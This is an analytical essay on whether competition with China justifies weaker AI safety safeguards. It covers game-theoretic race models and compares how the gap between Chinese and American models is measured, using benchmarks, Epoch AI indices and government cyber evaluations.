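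- The rival is close. A developer whose rival is years behind can spend months on testing and still be first. A rival's model that matches the leader's on tests neither company designed would support this premise, as would a rival's stock of chips large enough to train one. A wide gap that persists over several generations of models would count against it. So would a rival that is already far ahead, because weaker safeguards would not be enough to catch up.
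- The rival is heading for the same goal. A government that mainly wants cheap AI in its factories competes for customers but isn't racing to AGI. Budgets, chip allocations and internal orders are better evidence of intentions than speeches. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that many frontier models are open-weight and that researchers still move between countries, which they would not expect in a real race.
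- The safeguards cost enough time to change who is first. Two weeks of testing matter little to a company with a six-month lead. A developer could support this premise with schedules showing that a particular safeguard held up a release while a rival overtook it. Records that put the delay down to a shortage of chips would count against it. Some safeguards may even protect a lead, since better security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model.
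- Being second is worse than the added risk. Evidence that new AI capabilities turn quickly into weapons, or into faster AI research, would support this, and evidence that followers soon catch up would weaken it. Tests can also show how much more dangerous a model is without the safeguard. But how bad it would be to live under a rival's dominance is partly a moral judgement.
- No agreement is available. A rival that has rejected offers with workable inspections, or has cheated on similar deals, supports this premise. Successful agreements between the same parties count against it. A developer that lobbies against a law binding its domestic competitors is in a poor position to complain that nothing binds them.
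- Moving faster does not speed the rival up. This is plausible if the rival's pace depends on something the leader cannot affect, such as its supply of electricity. Rivals that copy each new method, or raise their budgets after each release, are evidence against it.

### Putting the premises into one inequality

Most of these premises can be partly true, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how they trade off.

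Let *p0* be the chance that the rival is first if the developer keeps its safeguards, and *p1* the chance if it weakens them. Let *r0* and *r1* be the chances that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe, with and without the safeguards, if the developer is first. *C* is the loss in a catastrophe and *L* is the loss if the rival is first. With safeguards, the expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its probability) is *p0L* + (1 − *p0*)*r0C*. Without them, it is *p1L* + (1 − *p1*)*r1C*. Weakening the safeguards pays only if it lowers the total, which means that

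(*p0* − *p1*)*L* > ((1 − *p1*)*r1* − (1 − *p0*)*r0*)*C*

The left side is the benefit of making the rival less likely to win. The right side is the harm from making the developer's own system more dangerous, including the extra chances to cause a catastrophe that come with winning more often. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning if the safeguards stay, and the developer's own system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and 3 per cent without.

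| Rival's chance of being first without the safeguards | Fall in that chance | Added chance of catastrophe | How large *L* must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 1.70 points | more than 0.17 of *C* |
| 25% | 5 points | 1.55 points | more than 0.31 of *C* |
| 29% | 1 point | 1.43 points | more than 1.43 of *C* |
| 30% | none | 1.40 points | no loss is large enough |

Someone who thinks a lasting world dictatorship would be nearly as bad as human extinction should accept the trade at 25 per cent and refuse it at 29. The rival and the danger are the same in both rows, and only the safeguards' effect on the competition differs. A speaker who says how frightening the rival is must therefore also say how much the safeguards help it, or half of the argument is missing.

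The claim about a less careful company is weak by this test. If the only harm from that company's victory is that its system might cause the same catastrophe, *L* is the probability of that catastrophe multiplied by *C*. In the 25 per cent row, the rival's system would have to be more than 31 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe, over ten times the figure for the developer's own system without safeguards. In the 29 per cent row, no probability is high enough to justify weaker safeguards.

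The calculation counts only the danger from whichever system comes first, and it treats being first as a single event, although a lead can change hands many times. It leaves out the benefits of having useful AI sooner and the value of extra months for safety research. It also assumes that the rival's safeguards stay the same. If the rival weakens them in response, the developer will have helped make the rival's victory more dangerous.

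The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the losses. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, but if a company comes second, the loss may be mostly its own revenue. Weakening the safeguards can therefore be worth the risk for the company but not for the public, even if both agree on all the probabilities.

Finally, other measures might reduce the threat without weakening safeguards. Suppose chip controls could also lower the rival's chance from 30 to 25 per cent. Leaving aside any drawbacks of their own, they would be better than weaker safeguards however large *L* was, because they would bring the same benefit without the added danger. An agreement that slowed both sides might be better still.

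### Why knowing the rival's position can be dangerous

The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, drops that assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race, which later researchers have extended in several ways.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

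Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore works much like the ratio of *L* to *C* above. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

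How willing a team is to cut corners on safety depends heavily on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, and it would risk disaster in a race it might have won anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and so take more care, while weak teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, a team close behind the leader knows exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake.

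Suppose that enmity is at its maximum and the leader's capability is 0.3 above the follower's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.5. It would then have nearly an even chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To remove that incentive, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3. It then wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have chosen complete safety and still won.

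With µ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and differences in capability matter little. The model assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once and that the team with the highest score always wins.

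*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck helps determine the winner. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much better performance improves a state's odds. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99 per cent chance when it is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state can greatly improve its odds by giving up a little safety.

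Their model also narrows the earlier warning about information. States cut corners when they learn that they are close, but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time. The warning therefore depends on the same assumption as the case for racing, that a small lead settles the contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases but concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

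They also consider races in which either side's experiments can cause the disaster. In most of the cases studied, both sides then take less care, because each bears the burden of its own caution while the other shares the benefit. This kind of race fits AI better than one in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since several companies already run powerful models at the same time.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took a more favourable view of openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster affecting both firms becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and if the danger is high enough, mutual racing is no longer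 stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two results differ because firms in the 2013 model can use what they learn only to undercut each other, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to notice that a rival has sped up and speed up in response. This is a reason for regulators to check claims about a rival in confidence first. They could then learn how close the rival is without telling every competitor how much safety it would have to give up to win.

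### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries for it alone gets nothing. In a race that works like a stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best result for each side, and a side races only because it fears that the other will.

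Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs twice. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race because they think it is more dangerous than supporters of racing admit. They then lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. The last column below adds an invented stag hunt. Each number is one side's payoff, and only the order of the numbers distinguishes the games.

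| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | After both revisions | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the revised payoffs that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. Their case depends on a further benefit from cooperation, which they argue for separately, citing shared safety research and jointly enforced rules. If that benefit raises the value of mutual restraint to 4, as in the last column, each side does better to hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

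Which game is used to describe an AI race often depends on which factors are included in the model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's. That formula has no term for an accident that harms both countries, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The result would be right if the danger of accidents were small or far off, but that is an assumption built into the formula, so the result is not evidence for it.

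In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) account for the risk of an accident and find four possible situations between a leading and a lagging state. When the states are nearly level and fear each other more than a loss of control, both race. If they fear a loss of control enough, both pause. Between these two cases is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does too. In the fourth, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Restraint is more likely when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

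Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, a figure that is in dispute, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Yet the group concedes that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, which goes against the institute's campaign.

Companies reasonably complain that restraint by one of them achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model of three competing developers moving from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. This takes them 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the rule. When one developer alone adopts the slower pace,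 its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario. He also chose a strength of competition that would make developers race at the speed he had assumed, so the results cannot show how hard real companies race. If the pattern is right, though, it is a reason to adopt a rule that binds everyone rather than to have no rule.

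Agreements between unequal rivals are harder to reach but may still be possible. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the size of the gap between the rivals affects whether such a pact is possible, as well as whether a delay is acceptable.

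### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests on the dominance doctrine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him, say supporters of racing must also assume that AGI is feasible soon, that a country's security depends on who gets the power to dominate, and that some other country is racing or probably will.

If all of this is true, coming second differs from an ordinary commercial or military setback because the loser might never regain the power to make its own decisions, including those about AI safety. *L* would then be close to *C*, and even a small increase in the odds of winning could justify some added danger.

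Supporters of racing can also argue that it adds less danger than it seems to. Some safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need those systems to study them. Capable AI may also do much of the safety research itself. Slowing down would then delay safety research too, so the delay would give less protection than its length suggests. AGI that worked as intended could also bring cures and economic growth, and each year of delay would harm people who need them sooner.

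Amodei makes the political case, telling ChinaTalk that a large number of very intelligent AI systems would be "a source of a lot of power in many different ways". According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, his fears include huge cyberattacks, swarms of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship that can watch everything its subjects do. He worries about China in particular because it is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. People can prefer that such tools belong to governments that voters can remove, even if they don't think American companies are especially virtuous.

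That preference depends on what the winner does with its power. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei would forbid democracies to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. The loss from a rival's victory is how much worse the world would be than if a democracy had won. If the democracy also used AI for surveillance and propaganda, that difference would shrink, and the case for taking risks to win would weaken.

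The competitive threat would justify weaker safeguards only if the lead over China were so small that testing would erase it. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and largely need to avoid squandering it. That argument mainly supports limits on what China can buy, rather than weaker safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* contends that the lead in computing power is large and that safeguards use up little of it. If that is right, a country can keep both its lead and its safeguards.

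### The case against racing

Arbel and Tokson object that the AI race has no end point. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but military AI can keep improving, so a lead gives only a temporary advantage. To make the advantage permanent, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into lasting submission. They argue that officials should say so publicly if this is what they mean by winning.

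They also argue that going faster helps competitors. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The timing suggests that o1 helped DeepSeek, but timing alone can't show how much, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea.

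Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads do last. A few countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. AI software spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and staff who change employers. But AI also needs chips, and a country that can keep chips from its rival might hold a lead that it would otherwise lose through published research.

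In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies keep some work private and release the rest late. Still, the more knowledge leaks, the less a developer gains from sacrificing safety to be first.

The sharpest disagreement is over AI that improves itself, which might make a lead permanent before the leader's knowledge leaks to rivals. Arbel and Tokson accept this as a possible exception but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that domination may require a lead of many steps. For example, a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also argue that the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres behind it, though they acknowledge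 that none of these arguments is conclusive.

Very fast self-improvement would bring the leader the largest gain, but they also argue that it makes losing control more likely. This undermines the dominance doctrine's assumption that the leader keeps control.

Racing also leaves less time for the safety research that supporters count on. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And research on how models behave does not by itself stop a government from misusing an obedient system, or a rival from attacking because it fears being left behind. Rendall and colleagues add that the country that starts a race may not win it.

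Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. Anyone who says China will race regardless is therefore also predicting how China would respond to American restraint.

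## How far apart are the rivals, and how is the gap measured?

Anyone with a Chinese model can test how good it is, though nobody can be sure how China would respond to American restraint. In most careful measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other reports that year gave a gap of 3 per cent or said it had closed. Few of these figures are simply wrong, but they measure different things, so a speaker can choose a respectable number to stress the threat or play it down.

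### Easy tests and hard tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to several models. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the leading Chinese model, scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of about 3 per cent. The gap had been about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a similar figure from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, in which the gap fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Abiri takes this as evidence that leads in AI don't last.

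Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. When two models can both do nearly everything in a test, their scores will both be close to the maximum, however different the models are. The percentages also depend on whether one counts points scored or points lost. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so one could equally report that DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more points.

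The effect is easy to see in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In April, CAISI (2026) compared an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, with several American models on nine benchmarks, seven of which are below.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
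| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, non-public (translating programs) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Someone who looked only at the mathematics results would conclude that China had caught up. CAISI combines all the results using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ converts any number into a probability.

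CAISI reports ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better on any given task. The resulting gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it about 7 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 solves an easier task 99.9 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it 98.6 per cent of the time, a gap of only 1.3 percentage points.

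Questions and answers from old tests also circulate online and end up in the data that developers train on, and developers can tune a model towards a famous test even without seeing the answers. On DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. Leaked tests don't explain the whole difference, though, because the hacking benchmark in the table is public and the gap there is the widest.

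*How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, found that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. Both kinds showed much the same trend over time, so public tests are still useful for judging whether a gap is growing. Private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose systems may be poorly configured. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

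### From points to months

Researchers usually express the gap in time by finding the date when the leader had the follower's current score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average three months and about 7 points behind the frontier. In May 2026, it put the gap at four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

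For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark data. They treated the open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. Epoch's average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six if the open-weight model had needed the higher best estimate, so anyone who quotes the first figure should also quote the second.

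Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, which only indirectly compares China with the United States. The two comparisons are similar in practice because most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. Epoch's scores also allow a direct comparison of Chinese and American models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi was at least five months behind when it came out. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

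A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method matters. GPT-5 raised the frontier of Epoch's index to 150 on 7 August 2025. Suppose a rival's model scores 150 on 7 February 2026, two days after GPT-5.3 Codex raised the frontier to 155.9.

| Method | The rival's gap |
|---|---|
| Time since the frontier first reached 150 | 6 months |
| 5.9 points, if the frontier rises by 15 points a year | 4.7 months |
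| 5.9 points, at the pace of the previous six months (about 11.8 points a year) | 6 months |
| Time since Gemini 3 Pro, if uncertainty lets the rival count as its equal | 2.7 months |
| 5.9 points as a share of the frontier's score | 3.8 per cent |

The first two answers differ because the frontier rose more slowly than 15 points a year in those six months. If it had jumped by 10 points, the gap would have been worth eight months at the assumed pace, but the rival would still have been six months behind by date. Analysts should give both measures, especially after a sudden advance, because lag by date ignores how far the frontier has moved since it was at the rival's current level, and lag by points assumes steady progress.

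A percentage of an index score is the least informative of the five measures. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, only 19 per cent below the frontier of February 2026, although it was almost three years older and far less capable. The scale's zero point is also arbitrary. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the rankings and the differences between models would stay the same, but the rival's gap would drop from 3.8 per cent to about 0.5. A small difference in score can also take half a year to close. Largely for these reasons, one report can put China a few per cent behind while another puts it many months behind.

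### One Chinese model, measured several ways

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb (2026), compared models on a composite index by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the top score had by then risen to 60.

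CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the government's own evaluation, rated the model lower. It found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 was within a few points of the American models. On PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have seen, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. CAISI ran the ability tests with the American companies' system-level safeguards switched off, so its results describe what American developers can build, which is more than the public can use. It also gave GLM-5.2 the wording that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, without which the model's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

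The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, tested models only on hacking. It published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One part of the evaluation had 70 short tasks, ranging from work a technically trained beginner could do to work for experts with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. The other part used simulated computer networks. In the main simulation, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

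| Tester and subject | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb, composite index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

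The lag tends to be longer when the developer wasn't involved in choosing the test and when the task takes many steps. UK AISI treats its simulations as weaker evidence, since it has only a few and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

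The lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, which suggests that China is catching up. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps. If they take a long time to do so, the lag will keep growing.

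### Did China erase the American lead in July?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied on Arena, a service that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less.

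Six days later the British and American testers published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target computer runs, while the best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

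Axios and the testers could both be right about what they measured, because a model can write web pages that people like and still be poor at a long technical attack. But most claims about a Chinese threat concern abilities that matter for national security, and the Arena rankings are weak evidence that China has closed the gap in those. The joint test was limited too, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the testers run only a few evaluations. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. A difference of a few points on that benchmark may also reflect the set-up, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this test and 21 per cent in CAISI's own report the same month.

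### What the newest results add

Most measurements since the summer put the lag at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking in October 2026. A month earlier, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, favours slowing AI down if safety requires it. That could tempt it to overstate the American lead, but its figure is close to the others.

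Six or seven months is longer than UK AISI's lower figure of four. The American jump in April may have widened the gap, as UK AISI thought possible. The difference might also come from the use of different tests, since nobody has published results on the same hacking tasks for both GLM-5.2 and the autumn models.

The ranking of the United States and China has been more stable than the size of the gap between them. CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025 and put it behind the best American models. In November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the best American models.

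All these comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low because leading closed developers don't always release their best systems, for safety or commercial reasons. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model six months after that release, outsiders will measure a lag of six months. The real lag is nine months, minus any time the Chinese company held its own model back. Only the developers know these dates, so regulators could ask a developer that claims to be barely ahead when its strongest internal model first reached a given score.

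A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. Epoch's researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A model half a year behind can evidently do serious harm in the wrong hands. The gap is relevant to who reaches AGI first, but assessing the threat from criminals requires looking at what the model can do.

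### Money and users

Investment and revenue measure how much a country can afford to spend on AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2025, and that China had no equivalent boom. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030.

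These sums are large enough to matter, but they measure the inputs to AI development rather than the results. A developer that builds an equally good model for less money looks weaker on this measure than it is. Low revenue can also come from a decision to give models away, as most leading Chinese companies do.

China does better when the gap is measured by adoption. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee attributed this to the models' low price, the freedom to customise them and their near-frontier performance. As an example of the price difference, UK AISI paid about 85 dollars for one long attempt at its simulated network attack with Opus 4.6, and put the cost with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.19 dollars.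 The committee fears a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before Congress paid to remove it.

If winning means that the world runs on American technology, as David Sacks put it, adoption is the right measure. It is a poor guide to who is closer to AGI, because a business that needs to sort invoices has no reason to pay for the most capable model. User figures can also cover different periods. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. ChatGPT's lead in monthly users would be larger still, because a weekly count leaves out people who use it only once or twice a month.

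China might also do more with a weaker model. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest in applications, since it already leads in most kinds of advanced manufacturing. A country that puts last year's AI into its factories and drones may gain more than one that uses this year's AI to answer questions. This is a serious worry, but weakening the safety tests on frontier models would do little to address it. Qian complains that Americans often count such advantages when they judge the AI race, so China seems to be catching up even when evaluations consistently put its models months behind. She thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

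### Chips and the future gap

The United States and China are furthest apart in computing power. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much as China, and 80,000 Hours now puts the figure at roughly 16. Since training a better model usually takes more computing power, some analysts use the ratio to forecast how the gap between the two countries' models will change.

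America's advantage in computing power has been a poor guide to the gap so far. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. By that rule, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, at least twice any lag measured recently. This may be partly because new methods spread quickly between the two countries. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through smugglers, and American developers accuse them of distillation. American companies also have far more customers, so they probably use more of their chips to serve them, which leaves a smaller advantage in training than the totals suggest.

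Chinese developers may also be more efficient. Astral Codex Ten denies this and attributes most claims of it to bad accounting of chips, but Epoch's table gives some reason to doubt that. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B of July 2025 took about as much computation to train as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which came out days later. Alibaba's model scored 145.8 on the index and OpenAI's 140.8. One pair of models is weak evidence, particularly as the uncertainty ranges overlap and open-weight developers may tune their models harder for public tests. Epoch marks its estimates of training computation for frontier models as speculative, so comparisons between those models are even weaker evidence.

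The future gap depends on how many chips each side adds. Astral Codex Ten reports projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and with large American chip sales to China, only about twice as much. To see the effect on the total, suppose the United States starts with 10 units of computing power and China with 1, and the United States adds another 10.

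| Case | American total | Chinese total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 20 | 1.3 | 15 to 1 |
| Smuggling continues | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Large American chip sales | 20 | 6 | 3.3 to 1 |

The first and last rows are only one year apart in policy but end with very different balances. Washington decided in January 2026 to consider sales of chips up to the H200 case by case, so the number of licences it grants could greatly affect the gap.

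Analysts disagree about whether the gap will widen or narrow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, argues that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may push Chinese models up to nine months behind. 80,000 Hours similarly holds that China could not keep up without American help, which would mean that the United States can widen the gap by withdrawing that help. By contrast, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst doubts that American supremacy can last. He credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who get more out of Chinese chips. Astral Codex Ten expects China to solve its chip shortage eventually, but probably not before the 2030s.

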